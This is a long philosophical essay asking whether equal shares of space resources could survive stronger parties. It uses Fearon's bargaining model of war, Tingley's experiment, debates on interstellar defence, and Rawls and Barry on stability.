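Raymond Geuss, who taught philosophy at Cambridge, is less interested in repairing justifications than in finding out whom they serve. City Journal's *Philosophy and Real Politics, by Raymond Geuss* quotes him as writing, "I object to the claim that politics is applied ethics." He would rather begin with Lenin's question "Who, whom?" Truth and Power's *Raymond Geuss, Philosophy and Real Politics* recounts how he expands this into who does what to whom for whose benefit.

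Forethought's star credits look less impartial given that only Americans would receive them. A division by strength looks no more impartial, because somebody has to measure each party's power on a particular date, which benefits whoever is ahead then.

In his review of Raymond Geuss's *Philosophy and Real Politics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Hurka objects that Geuss has changed the subject. Geuss's questions help to explain why people act as they do, while the philosophers he attacks are asking how people should act. Hurka is right that showing that a division suits the Americans doesn't prove it unjust. But asking who benefits, as Geuss does, can still reveal that a scheme is not what its sponsors claim, and supporters of impartial shares have as much reason as anyone to want to know that.

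### An impartial division that a realist could accept

Realist philosophers can support ambitious proposals. Rossi and Sleat treat feasibility as separate from realism, and say that nothing prevents a realist from reviving the 1968 slogan "Be realistic. Demand the impossible." They also conclude that realism does not single out any one political programme.

A realist would object to a proposal that specifies shares but ignores power. In *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur*, Jubb doubts that agreement on moral principles for sharing resources would be enough, because people might not always follow the principles and would interpret them differently given different evidence. Equal shares of space would immediately cause disputes about interpretation. Two galaxies of the same size are not equally valuable if one is ten times further away, and people will disagree about how much the distance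 matters, so somebody has to settle the question and get others to comply.

*Rawls and Political Realism* defends Rawls against realists. It argues that they would have had a good case if he had stopped at principles, but that he also described institutions to carry them out, in the form of a property-owning democracy. Supporters of impartial shares could follow his example. They would need to say who keeps the register of claims and who acts when a party seizes more than its share. They would also need to explain why the enforcers would do their job when the violator is the strongest party, and why the people with the least power should accept the outcome. Equal shares make that last task easier, because being given the same as everyone else is a better reason to accept the outcome than being given what you could have defended.

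An enforcer also needs someone to answer to. In a lecture on humanitarian intervention, Williams imagined an organisation with wise leaders, unlimited money from generous billionaires and enough force to face down any state. Hawthorn, in his introduction to the essays, says it would overcome every difficulty except whom to answer to. Answering to governments would bring back their rivalries. If it could ignore them, it would answer only to something like the moral consciousness of humankind, which nobody can appeal to when the organisation misbehaves. A guardian of equal shares would have the same problem, and if it were strong enough to stop everyone else, it could also take everything for itself.

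Several enforcers might check each other, but each would need a reason to act against a violator instead of joining it. Whether such an arrangement could exist is mostly a factual question. Galston, in *Realism in political theory*, notes that realists and their opponents both accept that "ought" implies "can", and that much of their dispute therefore consists of deep disagreements about the facts. A realist and a defender of impartial shares might agree that equal terms would be legitimate but disagree about whether anyone would have the strength and the motive to uphold them.

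## When would a stronger party gain by overturning an equal division?

The second premise of the stability objection is that parties whose power would secure them more than an impartial share will take more. But a party can be stronger than its neighbour and still do better by leaving an equal division alone, as Buchanan showed with the figures for A and B. Political scientists use a bargaining model of war to work out how much stronger a party must be to gain by overturning the division. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used the model to ask why states that know war is destructive fight instead of agreeing to the outcome it would probably produce.

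### Chances and costs

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 10 units from the fighting itself, whoever wins. If A wins with probability *p*, A would get 100*p* − 10 on average from fighting. An equal split gives A 50, so A gains by fighting only if *p* is above 0.6. By the same reasoning, B gains only if *p* is below 0.4. When *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, an equal division holds without anyone to enforce it, even if one side is stronger.

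Now suppose *p* is 0.8. A expects 70 from fighting and B expects 10, so both do at least as well from any peaceful split that gives A between 70 and 90. An equal split now falls outside that range, and A would gain by overturning it unless fighting cost A at least 30 units. The table shows how the figures change with A's chance of winning.

| A's chance of winning | A expects from fighting | A's share in splits both would accept | Cost to A needed to protect equality |
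|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 to 70 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70 to 90 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 90 to 100 | 50 |

Even a party that is certain to win should leave an equal division alone if winning would cost it half of everything at stake.

The model also implies that rational parties have no need to fight. War wastes 20 units in total, so both parties always prefer some peaceful split. In Fearon's own example, two people divide $100 and can pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Each expects $30 from fighting, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both. When *p* is 0.8, then, an equal division will probably end with A threatening war and B giving up 20 units or more without a fight.

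### Why the numbers could be different

The model assumes that twice as many units are worth twice as much. For many people this isn't true of galaxies. Suppose the second 50 units are worth half as much to A as the first 50. If all 100 are worth 100 to A, then an equal share is worth about 67, and A gains by fighting only if *p* is above 0.77. But someone who wants the largest possible number of happy people would find the second half as valuable as the first, so they would gain by overturning an equal division at a lower *p*.

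A larger prize also makes fighting more attractive because, as Fearon points out, the cost of fighting in his model is relative to what the parties stand to gain. In the earlier example, the United States and China hold 10 units each and compete for 10,000, so a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects about 9,000. It would be content with half only if fighting cost it about 4,000 units, or 400 times everything it owns. Lost trade or money could not amount to nearly that much. Nuclear retaliation might still deter its leaders, because they would have to survive to benefit from winning.

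The parties may also disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, then A will demand at least 70 units and B at least 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon explains why comparing evidence often fails to resolve such disagreements. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had good reason to think their army was better than the Russians believed. The Russians would not have taken their word for it, and explaining their plan would have made winning harder. A government whose advantage was a secret cyberweapon would have the same problem, since demonstrating the weapon could let its rival fix the weakness it exploited.

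Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon thinks this is rarely a serious obstacle, because people can compensate each other or draw lots. He mentions mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and a loser who could still win by force might not. Galaxies are easy to divide compared with a throne, but military dominance over all of them is hard to divide.

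A party that meets these conditions has a reason to fight, but it may not fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. So premise (2) is too strong if it means that every party with something to gain will attack. The premise only needs to be true often enough, and one war may be enough if the winner can then keep everything.

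### A party with no power

Under the model, a party that cannot fight is not guaranteed any share. Suppose A and B are equally strong, C has no weapons, and each of the three holds a third of the 100 units. A and B each have about 33 units but expect 40 from fighting each other for all 100. To keep the peace, A and B must each get at least 40, which leaves at most 20 for C.

C could lose even those 20 units. If A takes them all, B still has 40, which is what it would expect from a war, so B has no reason to step in. A and B could also agree to take 10 each. C might keep something because A or B cares what happens to it, or because each would rather C have the units than its rival, but the calculation doesn't imply that either motive exists.

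If a few states or companies controlled all advanced AI, most people alive would be in C's position, as people not yet born already are. An equal division that holds when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore benefits only parties strong enough to count as A or B.

### When striking first pays

An equal division between equally strong parties can fail if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose that A and B each win 65 per cent of the time if they strike first and 35 per cent of the time if the other does. Whoever strikes first expects 55 units. An equal split gives each only 50, and no split of 100 units gives both 55.

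Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather both live than have a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the other for breaking his promise. In general, no peaceful split enforces itself when striking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs, measured as fractions of the prize. In this example, striking first raises that chance by 0.3, and the costs add up to 0.2.

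Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. Many European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. His point is fair for familiar weapons but less reassuring for a new technology that could disable an opponent's forces before they respond, since there would be no record of people living safely with it.

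### When power is about to shift

So far we have assumed that A's chance of winning stays the same. If it is about to rise, B may attack even though both sides would prefer an equal division to war.

Suppose A and B divide 100 units in each of five periods. They are equally strong in the first period, but from the second on, A has a 0.8 chance of winning a fight. Whoever wins a fight takes everything from then on, and each side still loses 10 units by fighting.

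If B fights immediately, it has an even chance of getting all 500 units, so it expects 250 − 10 = 240. If it waits until the second period, it has a one-in-five chance of winning the remaining 400, so it would then expect only 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting. A knows this and will leave B no more than 70 over the last four periods. Even if A gave B all 100 units in the first period, B would get at most 170 in total, so B fights immediately for the expected 240.

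An equal split in every period would have given each party 250, which is 10 more than either expects from the war. A would willingly promise to keep to it. But once A's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, it can expect 310 from fighting for the last 400 units and only 200 from keeping its word. B can work this out in the first period, so it cannot rely on A's promise unless something enforces it, such as an AI system. This is the commitment problem that Hobbes described, except that it arises here because power shifts after the promise, rather than because one party performs first.

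Increasing the losses from war is a surprisingly poor solution, because it also weakens B's bargaining position later and so makes waiting worse as well as fighting. In this example, B's losses from fighting would have to reach 150 units before it preferred to wait. Limiting the shift in power helps much more. If A's chance rose only to 0.6, B could get up to 250 units by waiting, and it would keep the peace if A gave it at least 90 of the first 100.

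Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain preventive wars. In his account, a declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. For premise (2), this means that the party most likely to break an equal division may be the one about to become weaker.

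### Tingley's experiment

In the model, a longer future together makes parties less likely to cooperate when power is about to shift, contrary to what people often expect. If the example above had only two periods, B would expect 90 from fighting and up to 110 from waiting, so it would wait. With three periods, it would expect 140 from fighting and at most 130 from waiting. Each further period adds more to the expected gain from fighting than from waiting, because B would spend that period as the weaker party if it waited.

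Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this on 72 students. In each pair, one student, A, offered the other, B, a share of one unit, worth a dollar, and B accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection led to a lottery that cost each of them 0.2 units and gave the winner the whole unit in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards. After each period, the chance that the pair would continue was 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the other half.

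Tingley took the prediction from a version of Fearon's model with no fixed end. B should reject any first offer when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ* is the chance of going on to another period, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c* is B's cost of fighting. When *δ* is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so students playing B should reject everything. They would expect about 2.1 units from the lottery and no more than about 1.6 from accepting. When *δ* is 0.3, the left side is negative. Students playing A should then offer 0.73, and students playing B should accept.

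Participants played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again in a second round. In the first round, the two groups rejected first-period offers about equally often. In the second, the group with the lower chance of continuing rejected 51 per cent of them and the group with the higher chance rejected 63 per cent. The evidence for that difference is weak (one-sided *p*-value of 0.08). The difference was much clearer among offers of 0.7 or more, where the groups rejected 35 and 61 per cent respectively.

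The students moved in the direction the model predicts, and more so with practice, but they remained far from its prediction of no rejections in one group and only rejections in the other. Low offers explain part of the gap. In the second round, students playing A in the first group offered only 0.63 on average, less than the minimum B should have accepted. But many students turned down generous offers that the model predicted they would accept, and many others accepted offers that it predicted they would refuse. Tingley's results are good evidence that a longer future can make people fight over a shift in power, but poor evidence that a government in B's position would definitely fight because 240 is more than 170.

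### Torres and Ćirković on war between the stars

Whether an equal division of space would hold depends partly on who would win a war there and how much would be lost in fighting it. Writing in *Futures* in 2018, the philosopher Émile P. Torres expected people who settled space to split into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions, and to develop extremely powerful weapons. Torres argued that no common power, or Leviathan in Hobbes's term, could govern across cosmic distances, so civilisations would always be either at war or in fear of each other.

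Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that the same distances protect people. An attacker would have to send its forces across light years and supply them from home, while the defenders would have their factories, sensors and weapons around them. He thinks this would give defenders an advantage of several orders of magnitude. Defenders who were about to lose could also destroy everything worth stealing. He also sees little reason to attack them, because even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended.

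He also thinks distance is less of an obstacle to government than Torres suggests, at least nearby. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System. They take years or decades to reach the nearest stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Delays reach thousands or millions of years only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. He is scornful of Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

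A and B in the bargaining model fight because they want more units or because they don't trust each other's promises, not because they are aggressive. Neither motive depends on biology, so both could remain in descendants who no longer have the aggression that natural selection gave us. This weakens Ćirković's argument that losing that aggression will make our distant descendants peaceful.

By Ćirković's argument, a conqueror has a good reason to leave settled systems alone and take undefended stars instead. This is also a problem for supporters of an equal division. If everyone already had title to a share of the stars, the undefended ones would mostly be those their owners had not reached yet.

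Finally, he makes an exception for cases in which one side has vastly better technology. He thinks such a gap could arise if we met aliens, but that it is highly unlikely between groups descended from humans. Much of the recent worry about AI is that it could create such a gap between groups of humans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if AI systems speed up their own improvement enough, even a small lead could soon become decisive. If so, his exception covers the case that most worries people who raise the stability objection.

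### Millidge on war between galaxies

In November 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge examined the military question in more detail by imagining a war between two civilisations of about equal strength, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Each can use nearly all the energy in its own galaxy, and neither can travel or send messages faster than light. Millidge considered three kinds of weapon.

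A laser attack arrives without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If a whole galaxy's lasers hit Earth together, they could blow it apart within milliseconds. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a star will be by then, but not where a space habitat will be if it changes course at random every few thousand years.

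Projectiles travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light can correct their aim as they approach. They are slower than light, though, so a defender who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. The defender could deflect a projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that one pushed slightly off course will usually miss everything.

Invaders have to slow their ships down when they arrive. Braking with rockets would point a bright exhaust at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years, which could reveal the attack. The invaders would then have to build an industrial base from nothing while fighting people who already had one.

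Millidge concluded that an attacker would probably use up more resources in the war than the conquered galaxy was worth. In the bargaining model, such an attack would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain. But Millidge allowed for attackers who simply hate their victims, and thought that a young or careless civilisation would be easy to destroy. A prepared civilisation would have to spread out and keep moving to stay safe, although building around stars would be more efficient.

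### Checking the physics

Millidge is not a physicist and warned that some details could be wrong. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the essay, lists nine objections. The largest is about how laser beams spread. A wider array of lasers can produce a smaller spot at a given distance. Millidge thought an array thousands of kilometres across could hit a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy.

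The reviewer is right that this is far too small, but gives inconsistent figures for how large the array should be. By the review's own formula, focusing visible or near-infrared light on a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres would require an array roughly 50 to 100 million kilometres across, about a third to two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A civilisation that had surrounded its stars with solar collectors might be able to build one. Attacking is therefore harder than Millidge thought, which strengthens the conclusion. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) likewise argues that most ways of attacking another galaxy fail because the attacker cannot deliver enough energy to the target.

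The reviewer also objects that deflecting a projectile would take a lot of energy, around 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a billion kilograms. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still use about a million times more energy than the defender. A better objection is that the black holes Millidge suggested using as shields have gravity that bends light around them and can focus it on the far side.

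The reviewer thinks that defence probably does win between galaxies despite these errors. But the review also criticises Millidge for assuming that the two sides were equal, which matters a great deal here because the stability objection is about unequal sides. A civilisation with a thousand times the industry of another might win even if it wasted most of its projectiles. Millidge's analysis shows that distance favours the defender when other things are equal, but not how large an advantage an attacker would need to overcome that.

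### War closer to home

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to seize a holding with those needed to protect it. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that people usually understand it as a feature of two particular parties and a particular territory, rather than of the whole world. There is therefore no reason to expect the same balance everywhere in space. Millidge accepted that defenders would have a much smaller advantage between neighbouring stars, where an attacker's information would be years old instead of millions of years old.

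Within the Solar System the attacker may have the advantage. Satellites are easy targets because they follow predictable paths and carry little fuel for dodging. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. *Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) describes a hypothetical cold war between powers that can throw asteroids at each other. Attacks could come from many directions, nobody could build fortifications against them, and the victims might not see them coming in time to strike back.

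Branwen adds that the victims might not know who had attacked them. In the bargaining model, much of what an attacker loses by fighting comes from retaliation. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous therefore expects to lose little, and the table above shows that an equal division has little protection when losses from fighting are low. This is speculative, and powers with good enough telescopes might track every large asteroid and anyone who moved one. In any case, the first disputes over space resources will take place on Earth, among people who can reach each other's factories, power supplies and homes.

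### Before and after settlement

If attackers have the advantage in the Solar System and defenders have it between distant stars, an equal division is in most danger before people settle the star systems they own. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever holds them first could hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

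MacAskill compares three ways of making that first distribution, which strong defences would protect equally well whether it was fair or unfair. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep their power. If someone auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would keep their wealth. If people followed a principled procedure but chose the wrong one, they would be stuck with its results too.

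One objection is that defenders have never kept their advantage for long. Attackers developed artillery that could defeat castles, and armies learned to get past trenches. MacAskill accepts this history but thinks a civilisation could eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which no new weapon would upset the balance. Until then, anyone relying on distance to protect their galaxy would run the risk that someone invents a way to overcome it.

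The prospect of safety once settlement begins makes the period before it more dangerous. If the winner of an early war can expect to keep its gains for billions of years, it has more to gain, and the losses from fighting are smaller relative to that gain. Shifts in power also matter more, for the reason Tingley tested. A state that expects to fall behind just before settlement begins would remain weaker for as long as the division lasts, so it would have more reason to attack while it still could than if it could hope to recover later.

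This period could be short. According to MacAskill, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A rival that launched later could not overtake them. The ships would need millions of years to reach even the nearest large galaxy, but who got there first might depend on what happened in the few years around the first launches.

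An equal division that survived those years would be about as hard to overturn by conquest as any other. However, distance protects whoever controls a star system, who may not be its legal owner. Someone on Earth with a fractional title to a distant star would depend on the people or machines running it to send back what they owed. If they stopped, the owner would have to attack a defended system to enforce the claim, and would be at the same disadvantage as any other attacker.

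## Would shares that follow power last any longer?

If an equal division is too fragile to be worth adopting, the obvious alternative is to divide shares according to power. The strongest party would have no reason to attack on the day it signed such an agreement. It might have one years later, depending on how power changes and whether the parties care about anything besides the size of their shares.

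### When the odds stay the same and when they move

In the earlier bargaining model, if A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war for all 100 units, it expects 70 from fighting and B expects 10. A power-tracking split would divide the units in the same 7-to-1 ratio, giving A 87.5 and B 12.5, and neither side would gain by attacking. An equal split would give A 50, which is 20 less than it expects from war. Supporters of impartial shares have to concede that if the odds never change, the power-tracking split will last and the equal one probably won't.

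Now suppose that A and B are equally strong when they sign. A treaty that divides the units according to power and an impartial treaty would both give each side 50. If A's chance of winning later rises to 0.8, A expects 70 units from fighting, compared with 50 under either treaty, so it has the same incentive to break either one.

An unequal split that matched power when the parties signed it can also break down, sometimes because the party with the smaller share has reason to fight. If A holds 87.5 units and its chance of winning drops below 0.775, B gains by fighting. Any fixed split lasts only while A's chance of winning stays within a range 0.2 wide, because the two sides would together lose 20 of the 100 units by fighting. That range is 0.4 to 0.6 for an equal split and 0.775 to 0.975 for this one. Basing the split on current power puts A's current chance of winning inside the range,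 but a later shift in power may move it outside.

### Renegotiating as power changes

The natural remedy is to revise the shares whenever power shifts. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) mentions a model by Robert Powell in which war is most likely when power no longer matches the existing distribution of benefits. If that is right, regular revision should prevent some wars, though it can also cause others.

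In the earlier example with five periods, A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first period. A treaty that adjusted to power would give B 50 units in the first period and about 74 of the remaining 400, for a total of about 124. A would never have a reason to break this treaty, but B would attack at once because it expects 240 units from fighting immediately. A fixed equal split would be better for both than war, but B could not rely on A to keep to it.

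Temporary strength causes a similar problem. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of revolutions. Poor people are sometimes organised well enough to threaten a revolution, and the rich would prefer to prevent one by promising redistribution. But the rich cannot bind themselves to keep redistributing once the poor are weak again, so the poor may revolt while they can. A state with a two-year lead in AI would be in the same position as the poor if it expected its rivals to catch up. A treaty whose shares followed power would give it a large share for two years, whereas a war might give it one permanently.

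Shares of the long-term future would also be a source of power, since a party with more energy and matter can build more weapons. Fearon modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory when the current division determines each state's chance of winning a war. In the simplest version, state A proposes a division in every round, and state B accepts it or fights. The outcome depends on how much a state's chance of winning rises with extra territory. The table applies Fearon's formulas to an example in which A starts with 80 per cent of the territory. In this example, a war reduces B's payoff by a tenth of what all the territory yields in one round, and both states value each round at 90 per cent of the one before.

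| Gain in A's chance of winning from 10 more percentage points of territory | A's chance of winning at the start | Result of repeated bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.65 | A gives up territory until it holds about 52 per cent |
| 10 points | 0.80 | A takes a tenth of a percentage point per round until B has nothing |
| 15 points | 0.95 | A takes larger and larger amounts until B has nothing |

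When territory matters least, B has a 35 per cent chance of winning with only 20 per cent of the territory. B can therefore demand more, and A concedes territory until their shares are nearly equal. When territory matters most, each gain makes A's next demand harder to refuse. Fearon showed that these two patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight instead of accepting an offer, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction.

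In the middle case, A's share of the territory always equals its chance of winning a war, yet B still loses everything because no single slice is worth fighting for. This result depends on A making all the proposals, and a different procedure might protect B. But it shows that matching shares to power in every round does not guarantee that the weaker party will keep anything.

If distance lets small holders defend themselves well, as Ćirković and Millidge argued, repeated bargaining between settled star systems might make their shares more equal even if no one cared about fairness. Near Earth, repeated bargaining might leave one party with everything. It would not help people without forces of their own in either place.

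Bargaining can also break down when a small concession would sharply change the odds of winning a war. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, which a state may fight to keep because it expects further demands once it has lost the advantage. Control over the first launches to other stars might be worth fighting for for the same reason.

### The race before each round

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* describes cooperation between states as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. If shares are regularly revised to follow power, states have to solve the bargaining problem again each time, knowing in advance that strength will decide the result.

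Suppose that A and B receive 100 units in proportion to what each has spent on weapons. If both spend 20, each receives 50 and has 30 left. But if A spends 25 instead, A receives about 56 and has nearly 31 left. B has the same reason to spend more. They stop only when both are spending 25. Each still receives 50, but weapons have used up half of the 100 units, so each has 25 left instead of 50.

Fearon describes work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which each side splits its resources between arms and production. If a small lead in arms is decisive enough, both sides want to put everything into arms, which leaves nothing to divide.

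Dividing shares once, by each party's power on a set date, would cause a race for power before that date, and revising them regularly would cause a race before each revision. An impartial rule gives nobody a larger share for having more weapons, but parties who doubt that the rule will last will still want them. Its advantage in avoiding races therefore depends on people expecting it to last.

### Cheating on terms that match power

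Matching shares to power can remove a party's reason to start a war without removing its reason to cheat. A would lose by openly fighting B for the last 12.5 units but gain by secretly taking one unit.

Barry made a general version of this charge against justice as mutual advantage. According to *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross 2001), he expected any theory of justice to define just terms, explain why people would keep them and show how the two answers fit together. He thought mutual advantage failed this test because the self-interest that gives people a reason to make an agreement also leads them to look for ways to break it without getting caught while everyone else complies.

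Gauthier's reply built on his case for constrained maximisers. He argued that people get better deals if others trust them, and that by far the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross also reports that Wolff responded to Barry by arguing that cheating threatens an agreement only if it is widespread and accumulates, and that whether it does is a question of fact.

Wolff is right about that, and the facts probably support Gauthier less in space than in ordinary commerce. A company that expects to trade with hundreds of others for centuries has good reason to protect its reputation. But if a few powers divide the galaxies, a violator might no longer need a good reputation after a single violation.

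Barry's charge does not show that impartial terms would last longer. Horton (1996), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, observed that many people will violate any principles of justice if they stand to gain enough, so showing that a compromise between competing interests might break down proves little. The same point applies to the stability objection to impartial shares.

Barry could show that impartial terms are more secure only if people had some motive besides self-interest. He thought most people want to live under rules that everyone could freely accept. Horton doubted that enough people have this motive for Barry's theory to rely on it. Cross recounts Diemut Bubeck's related criticism that Barry's approach would work only among people who already habitually restrain themselves for moral, ethical or religious reasons.

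### How people might come to support just terms

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, tried to explain where such a habit could come from. He argued that a conception of justice should generate its own support. When a society's main institutions follow the conception's principles, people living under those institutions should tend to acquire a sense of justice and want to act on the principles. Rawls calls a conception stable if this happens. He thought it would count against a conception if human psychology made this impossible.

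Rawls described the sense of justice as developing from childhood. Children come to love parents who love them, and later learn to trust people who do their part in shared activities. Eventually, when they see that just institutions have benefited them and the people they care about, they become attached to the principles of justice themselves. They might then keep fair terms even if they grew strong enough to break them.

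In his later book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls called an arrangement stable "for the right reasons" when people keep it because they accept its principles. He contrasted this with the stability of a modus vivendi, or truce. One of his examples was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, which Catholics and Protestants accepted only while neither could dominate the other. Another was a treaty between two states with opposed interests. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu 2021) recounts Rawls's view that each state would remain ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed.

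A truce could still become an arrangement that people support on principle. In the account that Basu summarises, people first accept democratic institutions because the alternative is civil war. If the institutions work well for long enough, people get used to compromising, see others doing the same and begin to trust one another. Their children and grandchildren may come to support the institutions on principle. Rawls hoped this would happen but said nobody could guarantee it.

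### Threat advantage

Someone might reply that people could learn to support terms that track power too. But Rawls writes in section 23 that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He is discussing how principles should rank competing claims, and he grants that trial by combat produces a ranking, since somebody wins. But he says that people accept principles of justice precisely "to avoid the appeal to force and cunning", so the ranking must not depend on anyone's ability to intimidate or coerce.

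Rawls illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each disturbs the other if they play at the same time. Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once, but Matthew prefers both to silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then imagines that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays. The same method would let him drum whenever he liked. Rawls concludes that a bargain can be fair only if it starts from a morally acceptable situation.

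Rawls later extended the idea beyond threats. In *Justice as Fairness*, he lists political power, wealth and native endowment alongside threat advantage (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He adds that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

Rawls presents his claim about threat advantage as an assumption, which a follower of Hobbes would reject. But the example also bears on stability. If Luke learned to tolerate noise, he could make the same threat as Matthew and demand more evenings. The original bargain would give him no reason to refrain, since it gave Matthew more evenings only for being harder to threaten. A person who learned to respect the principle behind that bargain would learn to demand more whenever they could.

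### The realist's rejoinder

A realist can accept all this about citizens but deny that it applies to the parties who will divide the long-term future. Rawls's citizens grow up under shared institutions that have protected them since childhood. Rival states don't, and neither would factions that owed their strength to AI. Rawls also assumes that people have roughly similar powers, so that "no one among them can dominate the rest", which would not hold if one party had a decisive strategic advantage. An equal division of the stars between the United States and China would therefore begin as the kind of treaty that Rawls considered unstable. The realist adds that shares that follow power at least give the strongest party no immediate reason to defect.

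That may be enough if the terms only have to last until settled star systems can defend themselves. Rawls's process might need generations, and nobody could count on having that much time before the first launches. But AI could also change the balance of power fastest in that period, so terms that satisfied the strongest party might not satisfy whoever was strongest a few months later.

Basu argues that self-interest can sustain an agreement through repeated changes in power, even without a sense of justice. In a well-established democracy, a governing party that tries to cancel an election needs many other people to cooperate. Citizens have a selfish reason to refuse, because they may need others to defend their own rights later. Losing parties can accept defeat rather than overturn the system if they expect to keep their rights and hope to win another time.

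Part of her argument is true by definition, since a democracy counts as self-enforcing only if everyone who could overturn it has a reason not to. It shows that a self-interested agreement can survive, but not that any particular one will. She also says that treaties differ from democracies, because a democratic agreement gives elected politicians their power and limits it, whereas states become stronger or weaker for reasons outside a treaty. A division of space would be more like a democracy if its parties got their power from shared institutions, for example by jointly controlling the factories that launched spacecraft, and more like a treaty if each party built its own weapons and AI systems.

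### When the parties care about fairness

Fairness can affect the outcome even if the parties are less principled than Rawls's citizens. Suppose A dislikes breaking terms it considers fair as much as losing 20 units. In the one-period model, an equal division then lasts until A's chance of winning exceeds 0.8, instead of 0.6. A split that tracked power would not get this protection if A saw it only as a record of who used to be stronger. A general reluctance to break promises would protect both divisions.

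A large, foreseeable shift in power is much harder for an agreement to survive. In the five-period example, A stands to gain 110 units by breaking an equal division once it has grown stronger, so its reluctance to break a promise would have to be worth at least that much. B would also have to know in advance that A was this reluctant. B would get 250 units in total if A kept its promise and about 120 if A broke it, while it expects 240 from fighting immediately. B would therefore need to be more than 92 per cent sure of A before it chose not to fight, and few governments trust a rival that much. Without an enforcer, an equal division probably fails in this case, but so does one that follows power.

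Concern for fairness can change the result even when power is fixed. With a 0.2 chance of winning, B gets 12.5 units from the power-tracking split and expects 10 from fighting. B will fight if it resents the terms so much that accepting them feels like losing three units. A could prevent this by offering up to 30 units and still be at least as well off as it expects to be after a war. But 30 units is more than twice what B's power alone would secure, and A would be offering it because B cares about being treated fairly.

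## Does an allocation that cannot be enforced stop being just?

Premise (3) of the stability objection is that if stronger parties will overturn an allocation, then justice does not require it, or it is not worth adopting. Anyone who doesn't already accept justice as mutual advantage needs a reason to believe the part about justice. The usual reason is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If an equal division of the galaxies cannot last, the argument goes, nobody can have a duty to respect it.

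### What people can't do and what they won't do

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that a theory of justice is false if it requires something a society is unable to do. But he points out that people often fail to do things they could easily do. He later expanded the argument into a book, *Utopophobia*, and his summary of it, *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), gives the example that he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he could.

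Estlund suggests that a person can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Suppose A and B each hold 50 units, and A is strong enough to take B's half and will do so. A can still keep the equal division, because it would succeed if it tried to leave its forces where they are and didn't give up. So "ought implies can" does not release A from a duty to keep the division. Premise (2) is a prediction about what strong parties will do, and it could be true of every strong party in history without showing that any of them was unable to hold back.

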